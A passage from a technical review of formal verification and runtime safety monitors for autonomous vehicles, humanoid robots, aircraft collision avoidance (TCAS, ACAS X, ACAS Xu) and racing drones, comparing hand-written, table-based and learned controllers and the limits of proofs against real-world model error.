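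A thin pole can still fit between the lidar points, and the gaps between laser beams widen with distance. *Certified Control* (Chow, Richmond and colleagues), an earlier account of the same project, describes one setting that rules out obstacles as narrow as 3.5 cm at 3.7 m, but only those at least 90 cm wide at 96 m, the stopping distance at 70 miles per hour. At that distance, it would reveal a car but could miss a motorcycle. The lidar certificate also can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock.

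Evidence from cameras is harder to check, because a painted line is a convention and doesn't physically block anything. Chow and colleagues had the monitor check that the proposed lane lines were parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the image. On recorded drives, the monitor caught several errors by a driver-assistance system, but it failed when paint had faded or other cars hid the lines. Sunlight on a concrete barrier can look like a lane line, so the researchers added lidar points to show that the lines lay on the ground. The monitor then had to rely on the controller's estimate of where the ground was.

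Certified control works best when the main controller can support its decisions with evidence. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this as their most basic assumption and contrast such a controller with a single network that turns sensor data directly into steering. Such networks are among the hardest controllers to verify, so a monitor would be most useful for them.

### Too much caution

A monitor that brakes for no reason can cause an accident, and people may switch it off. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. To find out what pilots would count as interference, researchers in 1995 had them dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers decided that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before a recovery would scrape the ground. One pilot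 thought that a single false alarm would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

Proofs tend to make a monitor stricter, because it is easier to prove a small set of states safe than a large one. Kopylov and colleagues' first definition of a safe state ruled out too many of the waypoints from the army vehicle's planner. They relaxed the definition and proved the theorems again, but they suspect it is still stricter than necessary. Certified control adds another source of false alarms. If a bug stops the controller from assembling its evidence, the monitor blocks the action even on an empty road.

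### When stopping isn't safe

A monitor also needs something safe to switch to. A car can usually brake, and a small aeroplane can circle. Many industrial machines can simply have their power cut, but a walking humanoid would fall over.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem at Siemens with a Unitree G1 that carries small cubes beside a conveyor. Light beams guard the open side of its workspace, and if a person breaks them, a safety computer orders the robot to stop. In a comparable system for ordinary machinery, two switches cut the power, with about 1.5 dangerous failures per billion hours. But the humanoid needs power, working sensors and a working controller to keep its balance. It may fall if it stops too abruptly, and if it has one foot in the air, it generally has to finish the step first.

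The robot's worst-case response time is estimated at about 1.1 seconds, most of which it spends coming to rest. In that time, a person walking at the safety standard's assumed speed of 1.6 m/s would cover 1.76 m, which is more than the width of the robot's workspace. In 12 trials that cut the wireless link, the robot came to a balanced stop within 1.3 seconds every time. But nobody has established how often its balance controller fails, so the stop is not claimed to be certified.

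Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, tried to predict when a humanoid can stop safely. They simulated its stopping controller from many states and trained a neural network to recognise the states from which stopping led to a fall or collision. The robot could then stop itself before it entered such a state. On states recorded during five new runs of a real G1, the network identified 94.1% of the unsafe states but raised false alarms on 30.0% of the safe ones.

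Setting the network's threshold to catch more unsafe states also makes it misclassify more safe ones. In simulation, one setting caught 99.4% of unsafe states but recognised only 62.1% of safe ones, while another caught 81.5% of unsafe states and recognised 98.9% of safe ones. When the simulated floor had more friction than usual, the share of unsafe states the network caught fell from 88.8% to 74.7%, because the robot tripped over its own feet as it slowed down.

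Sun and colleagues argue that their monitor meets a demanding industrial safety level because it catches over 99% of unsafe states. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the monitor, later wrote that it gives a probability, not a certifiable guarantee. The later judgement is more convincing, because the monitor is now a trained network that nobody has verified, so it lacks the simplicity that was supposed to make a monitor trustworthy.

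*Physical AI* (2026) recommends that designers stop assuming a humanoid will never fall. When the robot can't recover its balance, it should switch to a controlled fall, and a separate trained controller should then get it back up. This gives the monitor a fallback when standing still is impossible. But if the falling and getting-up controllers are neural networks too, a guarantee for the robot still depends on verifying learned control.

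## One task solved by written rules, a computed table and neural networks

Engineers have built three kinds of controller for aircraft collision avoidance: rules written by people, a table optimised by a computer, and neural networks that imitate such a table. The task is therefore useful for testing whether verification results depend on the method. Each system tracks nearby aircraft and, in roughly the last minute before a possible collision, issues an instruction to climb, descend or turn. The specification is unusually clear, because the system should prevent a near mid-air collision whenever a manoeuvre can still avoid one, and a near mid-air collision is defined as two aircraft coming within 500 ft (152 m) of each other horizontally and 100 ft (30 m) vertically.

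### Rules that people wrote

Large airliners have carried TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, since the 1990s. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes its logic as many if-then rules that work on straight-line projections of both flight paths. If the aircraft are about to pass too close, TCAS projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming the pilot takes five seconds to react, and picks the direction that gives more vertical separation. It then picks the mildest instruction in that direction that still gives enough separation. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one climbs and the other descends.

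Pilots sometimes ignore an instruction or fly the opposite way, so version 7.0 could reverse an instruction during an encounter, for example from "climb" to "descend". Two conditions often prevented this. *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*, by Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, reports that TCAS kept an instruction as long as it would work if the pilot obeyed, even when the pilot was plainly not obeying. TCAS also wouldn't reverse an instruction if the aircraft were at nearly the same height. *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a guide for pilots from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, gives the limit as 100 ft. Two aircraft that descended side by side could therefore keep their original instructions until they collided.

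This happened over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002. TCAS told the crew of a Tupolev Tu-154 to climb, but FlightGlobal reports that they descended, as did the Boeing 757 they were converging with. EUROCONTROL lists the reversal logic as a contributory factor in that collision and in a 2001 accident near Yaizu, Japan. Its analysts had known of the weakness since 2000, according to EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010). Zeitlin and colleagues counted 12 such incidents after 2000 and estimated that the flaw would cause one mid-air collision in Europe every four years. That estimate is rough because it extrapolates from two events at one airline.

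Version 7.1 corrected both conditions. TCAS now checks whether its own aircraft is following the instruction and, if not, bases its projection on the aircraft's actual motion. It can also reverse its instruction when the aircraft are at almost the same height. Zeitlin and colleagues support the change with simulations rather than a proof. In a standard international set of 1.14 million encounters in which only one of the two pilots obeyed, version 7.0 left 42.2% of the risk that would exist without TCAS, and the new logic left 32.0%. In encounters designed to provoke the flaw, near collisions fell by 46%. If every pilot always obeyed, the new logic would be very slightly worse than the old, but compliance would have to exceed about 99% for that to matter.

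This history partly supports the view that only engineered control can come with a guarantee. Because people had written the rules, other people could find the faulty assumption and replace it, but the rules themselves weren't guaranteed. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Safety analysis of upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (2009) attributes the original reversal logic to "certain assumptions and engineering judgment" that engineers had to re-examine after experience in service. Katz and colleagues add that any change to the rules can affect collision risk and the number of alarms in ways that are hard to predict, so reading each rule isn't enough to understand their combined effect.

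An existing proof would not have exposed the flaw either. In 1997 Lygeros and Lynch proved by hand that TCAS keeps a minimum vertical separation. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues point out in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016) that this proof assumed one aircraft would be instructed to climb and the other to descend. That assumption held at Überlingen, but the crew told to climb descended instead, and no minimum separation can be guaranteed when a crew does that.

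TCAS has made flying much safer, even without a full proof. Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which it cuts the risk of a mid-air collision to about an eighth when only one of the two aircraft carries it.

### A table computed from a probabilistic model

TCAS also raises many unnecessary alarms in busy airspace. Engineers found it hard to reduce them by adjusting the rules, so the US Federal Aviation Administration started again with ACAS X. Its designers wrote a model of how likely aircraft are to climb, descend or turn, and set a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for disturbing the pilot. They then used dynamic programming to compute a score for every instruction at each point on a grid of possible situations. In flight, the system interpolates between grid points and issues the instruction with the best score.

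In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked with the team building this table to examine a development version called run 13. They could not follow every possible flight from every grid point, so they first worked out a safe region for each instruction, which is the set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the instruction can't have a near collision.

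Suppose two aircraft fly level at the same height, head-on, and close at 800 ft/s. One receives an instruction to climb at 1,500 ft/min, which is 25 ft/s. The specification assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at no less than a quarter of gravity, about 8 ft/s². Once the aircraft has reached its climb rate, the height it has gained after t seconds is

25t − 25²/(2 × 8) ≈ 25t − 39 ft.

It must gain 100 ft before the horizontal distance shrinks to 500 ft. That takes about 5.6 seconds, so the instruction is safe only if the aircraft are more than about 4,950 ft apart when the pilot receives it. In the worst case that Jeannin and colleagues allow, a pilot who takes three seconds to respond accelerates downwards at a third of gravity during that time. Gaining the 100 ft then takes about 17 seconds, and the aircraft must start more than 14,000 ft apart.

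They then proved in KeYmaera that an aircraft never has a near collision if it starts in a safe region and every new instruction is safe when it is issued. Like the proof for ground robots, this one leaves the reaction time and accelerations as symbols. After that, a program needed only arithmetic to test all 648,591,384,375 grid points. For each point, it looked up the table's instruction and checked whether the point lay in that instruction's safe region.

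With a three-second delay, 15.2 billion points (2.3%) had an unsafe instruction when a safe one was available. With no delay, the figure was 2.4%. The other 97.7% includes points where no available instruction is provably safe, so it isn't the share of the table that is safe. The grid is finer in dangerous areas, and a rare situation counts as much as a common one, so the 2.3% isn't the probability of failure in flight.

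In one of the counterexamples, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 ft/min. A second aircraft, 4,000 ft ahead and 1,200 ft higher, is descending at the same rate, and the horizontal gap is closing at 180 ft/s. Without an instruction, they would reach the same height after 12 seconds, while still well apart horizontally, and be about 1,000 ft apart vertically when one passed over the other. But the table's instruction to the first pilot is not to climb. The first aircraft levels off after gaining another 155 ft, the second keeps descending towards it, and they pass within 67 ft of each other about 22 seconds after the instruction.

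Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to inaccurate estimates of when the aircraft would come into horizontal conflict, and the developers began to improve that part of the system. According to the 2016 article, the ACAS X team had independently found similar behaviour in simulation.

Many of the 15 billion points are less dangerous than the 2015 analysis suggests, because it assumed that the pilot would follow the first instruction forever. ACAS X can issue a new instruction every second, though it often delays doing so by design to avoid disturbing the pilot. When Jeannin and colleagues allowed for a follow-up instruction in 2016, between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples remained, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. They call the comparison a thorough test rather than a verification because it doesn't cover the values between grid points. Interpolation can make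 an instruction the best choice in the middle of a cell even if it isn't the best at any corner.

Both analyses also assume perfect measurements and an intruder (the other aircraft) that flies in a straight line. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) later removed the second assumption in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*. They treat the encounter as a game between two pilots and prove that, from certain regions, one pilot can always avoid a collision, however the other manoeuvres within set limits.

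People wrote the table's model and penalties, but its faults resemble those of a trained network because the table was optimised for good results on average, with no requirement that it be safe at every point.

### Networks that replace a table

ACAS Xu is the version of ACAS X for large drones, and it can also give instructions to turn. The tables for turning take up several gigabytes, which is a lot for a drone's computer. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons, to imitate an early version of the tables in about a thousandth of the space. Each network covers one combination of the previous instruction and the time left until the aircraft are at the same height.

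These networks became a standard test for verification tools. Ladner and colleagues still included them in the 2026 competition, with 186 checks and a limit of 116 seconds for each. When researchers first ran such checks, some took days and some never finished. Each check covers only one decision, such as whether the network orders a turn when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, but a collision depends on a series of turns.

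Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the series by working backwards from collisions:

1. Divide all possible near collisions into small sets, according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings.
2. For each set, calculate exactly where the aircraft were one second earlier, given the turn in progress.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid, run the networks on them, and discard every state from which they would have ordered a different turn.
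4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, which is where the system starts to act.

If the search gets back to that distance, it has found a route from a permitted start to a collision. If it runs out of earlier states for every set, no such route exists. The program runs the networks without having to bound their neurons, so the method works for networks of any size or type. However, it analyses a version of the system that rounds its inputs, so Bak and Tran replayed each failure on the original networks and made the grid finer if the failure disappeared.

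They made assumptions that favour the networks: perfect sensors, instant and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. For the full range of speeds, the search still usually found a failure in less than a minute, and the original networks failed too. In one case, a fast intruder approaches from behind, and the networks turn the drone back when it is already moving out of the intruder's path. In another, the drone is too slow to get clear even though it starts to turn as soon as the intruder comes into range. Training may not have caused the second failure, since a system with a longer range might have avoided it.

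Most failures involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran repeated the search with the drone flying at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. They covered 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and proved that the rounded version never has a near collision at the one-second intervals they checked. At 964 ft/s, just below that range, they found a failure in the original networks.

Random testing would have given a much more reassuring picture. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters, with starting states drawn evenly from the whole operating range. A batch averaged 17 failures when both aircraft flew at the same height, but only 0.07 when they started at different heights and converged, or about one failure per 21 million encounters. Across all 150 million encounters that started at different heights, no failure involved a drone faster than 343 ft/s.

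This supports the view that learned control can be verified, although the computer check of a learned controller over its whole operating range found it unsafe. The positive result covers only the rounded version, over a narrow range of speeds. Bak and Tran note that this version behaves like a large lookup table. Rounding gives the networks a table's main advantage for proof without the memory needed to store a table.

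### The same safe regions, applied to networks

The safe regions for ACAS X don't depend on the method used to compute the instructions, so they apply to networks as well. Teuber and colleagues used them as the control envelope for a set of networks that issue climb and descent instructions. VerSAILLE links the physical proof to the network check. Each network has six layers of 45 neurons. The analysis assumes an intruder in level flight and leaves out "clear of conflict", the message that no manoeuvre is necessary.

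The tool checked one case for each of eight previous instructions. For "do not climb" and "do not descend", it proved within 21 minutes that the next instruction never leads to a near collision from inside the invariant, over an unlimited time horizon. The other six cases were unsafe, and the tool listed every faulty region in them, between 5,259 and 49,428 per case, in about four to five and a half hours. In one example, the network's instruction wrongly switches from climbing at 1,500 ft/min to descending at that rate, and a near collision follows six seconds later. TCAS 7.0 had the opposite fault of sometimes failing to reverse an instruction when it should have.

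The two proofs don't extend far. When the intruder climbs or descends, both of those cases have counterexamples too.

Checks against one set of regions, proved correct once, found faults in both the table computed by dynamic programming and the trained neural networks. This is good evidence that how a controller is produced determines little by itself about what can be guaranteed.

### How far the results can be compared

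It would be tempting to rank the methods by these results, but they measure different things.

| Controller | Manoeuvre | Kind of evidence | Assumption about behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS II version 7.0 (Zeitlin and colleagues) | Climb or descend | Incidents and simulation | Pilots may disobey | Sometimes fails to reverse |
| ACAS X table, run 13 (Jeannin and colleagues, 2015) | Climb or descend | Proved regions, checked at grid points | Pilot obeys, intruder flies straight | 2.3% of points avoidably unsafe |
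| Vertical networks (Teuber and colleagues) | Climb or descend | Proof over ranges of inputs | Pilot obeys, intruder flies level | 2 of 8 cases safe |
| ACAS Xu networks (Bak and Tran) | Turn | Backward search | Instant turns, intruder flies straight | Unsafe, but rounded version safe at 1,000–1,200 ft/s |

The two results also come from different versions. Run 13 was a development version from 2015, and the ACAS Xu networks imitate an early prototype, so neither result describes the equipment in service today.

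Irfan, Julian and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*. They trained 50 networks on a prototype table for small drones, then computed reachable sets for the table and the networks using the same aircraft model and grid of 34.6 million cells. Both aircraft flew at fixed speeds. The distances below are the smallest horizontal separations the method could guarantee once the aircraft reached the same height. A distance under 500 ft means the method couldn't rule out a near collision.

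| Possible error in turn rate | Table | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 781 ft | 1,000 ft |
| 0.1° per second | 410 ft | 819 ft |
| 0.2° per second | 280 ft | 475 ft |

With an error of 0.1° per second, the method proved a guarantee for the networks but not for the table they imitate. This counts against the claim that replacing a table with networks must weaken what can be proved. It doesn't show that the table is more dangerous, because the method may overestimate the table's reachable set by more. In one test, where the aircraft started at the same height and turned exactly as instructed, the method guaranteed more for the table (2,756 ft) than for the networks (2,601 ft).

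The networks took longer to check than the table. For the table, the program only had to look up which instructions were possible in each cell, but for the networks a verification tool had to work them out, which took about four hours per network.

Irfan and colleagues also tested whether small changes in the input could make the networks depart from the table's instruction. They found such changes for every network they tested, and in one network only 67% of the sampled volume was free of them. The closed loop was still provably safe under their assumptions, so doing poorly on checks of single decisions does not show that a network is unsafe. Doing well on them does not show that it is safe either, because Bak and Tran's networks could do so and still allow a collision.

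The networks may not be needed at all. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compresses the tables without any approximation. A binary decision diagram works like a decision tree that stores each repeated branch only once. Many branches repeat because large regions of the table share the same instruction, so one table of nearly 90 million states shrinks to a diagram with 483,638 nodes. To check a rule about the instructions, a program computes the set of states that break it and tests whether that set is empty. Checking a rule about collisions would still require a model of how aircraft move.

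Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the 45 ACAS Xu networks with the tables. The networks matched the tables in at least 92% of the states where no manoeuvre is necessary, but in only 57% to 70% of those where one is. An average over all states hides this difference, because most states need no manoeuvre. The diagrams support one argument against learned control, since an exact copy of a table is easier to check than a network that approximates it. But computers optimised the tables and built the diagrams from them, so the diagrams are easier to check because of their form, not because people wrote them.

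### Adding a monitor to a system that only advises

In 2015 Jeannin and colleagues suggested using the safe regions to monitor the table's instructions. They also considered penalising unsafe instructions, either during the optimisation or in the scores that ACAS X adjusts in flight. For networks, Boniol and colleagues describe "safety nets" that keep pieces of the original table for regions where a network is unreliable. This corrects the worst errors but uses some of the memory that the network saved.

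At some grid points, a monitor has no provably safe option to switch to. There were at least 11 billion such points in the 2016 analysis that included follow-up instructions.

In airliners, the guarantee also depends on the pilot, because a proof that every instruction is safe to follow doesn't cover flights where the pilot responds late or incorrectly. TCAS is a kind of monitor, the last layer of protection after flight planning and air traffic control, but unlike the F-16's ground-collision system, it can't take over the controls. Zeitlin and colleagues report that in recordings from the airspace around Boston, most pilots didn't respond promptly and correctly to an instruction, and a relatively high percentage moved the opposite way.

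## Whether a proof about a model holds for the physical robot

The proofs about the braking car assume that its brakes deliver at least 5 m/s². On a wet road they might deliver only 3 m/s². At 20 m/s, the gap needed to accelerate safely then rises from 54.35 m to

20 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5²/2 + 21²/(2 × 3) = 83.75 m.

Suppose the road is wet and the gap is 60 m. The hand-written rule that satisfied the control envelope and the repaired two-neuron network both accelerate at 2 m/s². On a dry road, the car could brake half a second later and stop with almost 6 m to spare. On the wet road, it hits the obstacle at about 12 m/s (43 km/h). A Simplex monitor that assumed braking at 5 m/s² would not have intervened. Both proofs are still correct, but they assume more grip than the wet road provides.

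Luckcuck calls the difference between a design-time model and the real world the "reality gap". He lists three things to check about a feedback controller: that valid data from the real system support its model, that the program's simplifications are sound, and that the controller tolerates differences between the model and the machine. Proofs can help with the last two, but only measurements can show whether a model fits a machine.

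One kind of controller might still work better in practice when the model is wrong. Researchers have compared hand-coded and learned controllers on racing drones, which fly so close to their physical limits that small errors in a model can cause a crash.

### Three drone controllers and one simple model

*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) tests three ways to fly a four-rotor drone through seven gates as fast as possible. Two are forms of optimal control, which uses a model to find the best actions. In trajectory tracking, a computer takes hours to plan the fastest possible flight, and a model predictive controller then steers the drone towards its planned position at each moment. Contouring control also follows a planned path, but chooses its own speed along it. The third controller is a neural network with two layers of 256 neurons, trained by reinforcement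 learning. At each step, the network's reward is the distance gained towards the next gate, minus a small penalty for fast rotation. The penalty for a collision is 10 points.

All three controllers rely on the same simple model, which treats the drone as a rigid body. Song and colleagues tested them on that model, on a more realistic simulator that calculates the forces on the rotor blades, and on a real drone. In simulation, each controller flew from 50 random starting positions with a delay of 40 milliseconds. On the simple model, the tests also varied the drag and how much thrust each command produced.

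| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 44% (4.92 s) | 76% (5.03 s) | 100% (5.14 s) |
| Realistic simulator | 0% | 20% (5.34 s) | 100% (5.26 s) |
| Real drone | 0% | 50% (5.54 s) | 85% (5.35 s) |

The percentages are success rates, and the times are average lap times. Trajectory tracking was the fastest method on the simple model but failed in more than half the runs, because the fastest plan always uses all the available motor power. If the drone falls slightly behind or drifts off course, it has no power left to correct the error. The real drone crashed immediately after launch.

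In earlier work, engineers had achieved a 100% success rate in real flights with trajectory tracking, at 6.12 s a lap, by planning for less thrust than the motors could deliver. An expert had also made contouring control reliable at 5.8 s a lap by tuning it at the track. The 0% in the table therefore applies to a drone flown at its limit. With some thrust in reserve, trajectory tracking was more reliable than the learned controller, but about 14% slower.

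The learned policy also had an advantage because it had trained with the kinds of error that the tests introduced. Song and colleagues simulated the real drone's delay during training and varied the drag and thrust at random, a technique called domain randomisation.

Its results also show why a success rate isn't a guarantee. The policy completed every run in both simulators but failed in 15% of the tests on the real drone. On a more powerful drone, it later completed all 15 laps despite a large voltage drop from an old battery. At 95% confidence, however, 15 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%. Song and colleagues don't offer a guarantee for any of the three controllers.

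### A better objective

The learned policy might have beaten optimal control because training finds better solutions, or because it was solving a better problem. Song and colleagues used two experiments to distinguish between these explanations.

They first trained a network to follow the same time-optimal trajectory as the model predictive controller, with the same penalty for straying from it. Both completed the lap in about 4.9 s on the simple model and failed in the realistic simulator. The network followed the trajectory less accurately than the controller in both settings. Training therefore optimised this objective less well than the controller did, and it did not protect against errors in the model.

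Song and colleagues then used one training method for two objectives, without domain randomisation. The network trained to follow the trajectory failed in the realistic simulator, while the one trained to make progress towards the gates passed through all of them. It flew closer to the middle of each gate, which left more room for error, and it didn't have to get back on schedule after a disturbance. They conclude that the advantage came from the objective.

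Optimal control couldn't use that objective because its solvers need smooth functions, and progress towards the next gate changes abruptly when the drone passes one. *Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing* (Zhao, Guan and Li, 2025) avoids this problem with a controller that uses a hand-written model to predict the results of thousands of random variations on its current plan. The controller then averages the variations, giving more weight to the better ones. On a small circular track, the real drone finished in 6.56 s, compared with a calculated optimum of 6.33 s. A conventional contouring controller took only 5.84 s, probably because it didn't pass as close to the gates.

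Engineered control can therefore use the better objective too, though Zhao and colleagues report no success rates and didn't test what happens when the model is wrong. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) recommends that designers of real-world controllers in general optimise the task's goal instead of prescribing behaviour. This may produce better flying, but it doesn't specify what the drone must never do.

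### Fairer comparisons

Later work suggests that learned controllers aren't inherently robust. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues, 2025) argues that many earlier comparisons favoured learning. Researchers had trained networks on the exact task but tuned the hand-coded controller manually, often for hovering, and hadn't always given it the upcoming path. Kunapuli and colleagues gave both types of controller the same objective, practice flights and information about the path. Their hand-coded controller was a standard feedback law, and a computer tuned its eight adjustable numbers.

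In simulation, the learned and hand-coded controllers then followed a moving target about equally well, averaging 14.2 and 13.4 points out of 15. On a drone with a rigid arm attached, the hand-coded controller scored slightly higher, with 13.8 against 13.6. It eventually removed the error completely, while the learned controller corrected large errors faster but settled slightly off target. Speed mattered more when the drone had to catch a ball. With 0.79 s to reach it, the learned controller made 65% of catches and the hand-coded one 30%. With two seconds, both made nearly all of them.

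In the test most relevant to guarantees, Kunapuli and colleagues deliberately developed both controllers on an inaccurate model, in which motors respond instantly, then tested them with motors that lag and have limited power. The hand-coded controller scored 12.7 and the learned one only 2.9. The network had probably learned to switch between extreme commands faster than the lagging motors could follow. When it was trained with realistic motors instead, it scored 13.1, slightly ahead of the hand-coded controller's 12.6.

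This is compatible with the drone-racing results, since the network that Song and colleagues trained to follow a trajectory also failed when the model changed. Training can prepare a network well for errors that its designers include. When Kunapuli and colleagues varied the drone's mass, inertia and thrust by up to 20%, the network trained on such variations scored 13.6 and the hand-coded controller tuned on them scored 12.2. But a network can also exploit an error in a part of the model that nobody thought to vary.

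Results for walking robots are also mixed. In *Benchmarking Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robot Locomotion*, Akki found that learned control resisted pushes better, while model predictive control recovered faster from stumbles. The learned controller did worse on slippery and uneven ground than on flat ground with good grip. *Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control of Legged Robots with MuJoCo* (2025) reports that a standard model predictive controller made a real four-legged robot walk on two legs and controlled a full-sized humanoid.

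Sometimes engineers choose learning because they don't have a good enough model. Schperberg, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *MOBIUS*, built a two-legged robot whose unusually heavy forearms disturb its balance in ways that are hard to model. They therefore trained its walking controller by trial and error, and kept model-based control for crawling, which is naturally stable. For gripping, they added a filter that changes a command if it would break the limits on position, speed or force. They describe this as a safety guarantee, but it isn't a proof, because the filter's list of safe states comes from samples simulated over a limited time.

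### Errors in sensing and timing

Thirty-six cameras around the arena measured the position of Song and colleagues' drone 400 times a second, so the drone didn't have to work it out itself. Most robots have to estimate their state from their own sensors. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that raced with one camera, an accelerometer and gyroscopes. It won a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, beating the other autonomous drones and three human world champions. A neural network with three layers of 64 neurons set its motor commands 500 times a second.

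Before the drone flew, Bahnam and colleagues ran each of its controllers 100 times in a simulator, varying the drone's physical properties by up to 30%. About 90% of the runs succeeded. The simulated lap times closely matched the real ones, but the simulated crash rates were a poor guide to the real ones because the simulator didn't accurately reproduce errors in the drone's estimate of its own position.

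Some of those errors came from the accelerometer, which can't measure more than 16 times the acceleration of gravity. Hard turns, vibration and noise together exceeded that limit, the readings became wildly wrong, and the position estimate drifted until the drone crashed. The controller that won the main event completed five of its seven flights and crashed in the other two for this reason. In other flights, a camera cable bent and picked up interference from nearby electronics, which corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images. One drone flew more than 25 m without a valid image, passing through one gate before hitting the next.

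The network isn't much bigger than drone controllers that researchers have already verified, so a proof about it may be feasible. But Bahnam and colleagues acknowledge that the network treats the estimate of the drone's state as perfect. A proof with the same assumption would have been true during all of these crashes without preventing them.

A proof can allow for sensor errors and delays if they have known limits, as the proofs for ground robots do. If the car's speedometer can read up to 0.5 m/s too low, the gap the car needs before it may accelerate rises from 54.35 m to 56.7 m at a reading of 20 m/s on a dry road. With an exact speedometer, a brake delay of 0.2 s raises the gap from 54.35 m to 60.3 m, because the car may keep accelerating after the controller commands braking. Neither calculation covers a sensor that fails like the drone's accelerometer, whose errors went far beyond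 any limit that would leave the controller useful.

### Exact proofs and rounded numbers

Most proofs about neural networks treat every weight and sum as an exact number. But processors round the result of each operation, so the order of operations can change the answer. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so adding 1 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. Hardware that performs many additions in parallel may use a different order from one run to the next.

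*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that a verifier can correctly bound a network's exact output and still miss outputs that the network produces on real hardware. Szász and colleagues tested several leading verifiers, including β-CROWN, on which the winner of the 2026 competition builds. Each approved at least one network that could behave differently when it ran. The proofs therefore don't rule out that rounding could make an ordinary network unsafe. The tests don't show how often this happens, because Szász and colleagues designed the networks to expose the problem.

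Rounding can also break a mathematical property that a proof relies on. Some networks use the SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic, it never decreases as x grows, so a verifier could bound its output over a range by checking only the two ends. But *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that SoftSign sometimes does decrease in 32-bit arithmetic, so its largest output may lie between the ends.

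Hand-written controllers run on the same processors, so they are also subject to rounding errors. Near 54 metres, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.000004 metres apart, and rounding the gap introduces an error of a few thousandths of a millimetre. Because the braking rule takes only a few operations, an engineer can bound the total error on paper and add a centimetre to the gap to cover it. For a network with thousands of weights, a program has to calculate the bound. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* points out that programs which check the actual code don't cope well with large networks, so developers either go back to assuming exact arithmetic or rely on tests. Hand-written control has a practical advantage here because it usually involves less arithmetic.

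Developers can close the gap by fixing the precision and order of every operation and making the verifier follow the same order. The proof then applies only to that combination of hardware and software, so a new processor or math library may require a new proof. The fixed order can also prevent the parallel calculations that make networks fast.

### Verified software that failed

Even a proof about the code itself depends on assumptions about everything the code interacts with. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues reviewed and tested three systems that had machine-checked proofs and coordinated several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or caused wrong results. The bugs came from false assumptions behind the proofs, mostly where verified code interacted with unverified code.

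None of the three systems controls a robot, but robots have many such boundaries. A verified planner gets its map from a perception program, sends commands through a motor driver, and relies on an operating system to run it on time. In the study, the assumptions that failed concerned only a small part of the surrounding software, and a testing tool aimed at that part could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Testers can therefore use a proof's assumptions to decide where to concentrate.

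### The cost of allowing for a wrong model

Designers can assume the worst within some limit. If they prove the car safe for any braking rate above 3 m/s², the proof covers wet and dry roads but not ice. A car travelling at 20 m/s must then have a gap of 83.75 m before it accelerates, even in perfect weather. With a gap of 54.35 m, it may accelerate only if its speed is below about 15.7 m/s.

The same drawback appears in air traffic. Bansal (2020), in *Safe and Data-Efficient Learning for Robotics*, planned routes for 50 simulated drones over San Francisco so that they would stay apart in any wind up to a chosen strength. The stronger the assumed wind, the farther apart the routes had to be, so fewer fit. Worst-case methods can also take too much computation for a robot that has to keep its balance. *Adaptive Legged Locomotion via Online Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2025) says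 this limits their use in walking robots, and adds that domain randomisation has a drawback too, because it produces cautious controllers.

Bahnam and colleagues found a similar trade-off between speed and reliability. Their fastest network finished two laps in 16.56 s. Their most reliable one, trained with most physical properties varied by 50%, took about 23 s and succeeded in 38 of 43 flights. Choosing the limits is also difficult. During the fastest flight, the measured forces sometimes went outside the range that a 30% variation would predict. The drone finished the lap, but a proof based on that range would not have covered the flight.

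Better models would allow tighter limits, and researchers can learn such models from data. Bansal trained a neural network on flight data to predict how a small drone accelerates. A controller that used these predictions followed a planned path more closely than one that didn't. For a proof, designers also need a limit on the model's remaining error, which data alone can seldom establish with certainty. A limit estimated from data usually gives only a statistical guarantee. For example, if engineers measure 100 emergency stops and the car always brakes at 3 m/s² or more, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of stops on similar roads would be weaker.

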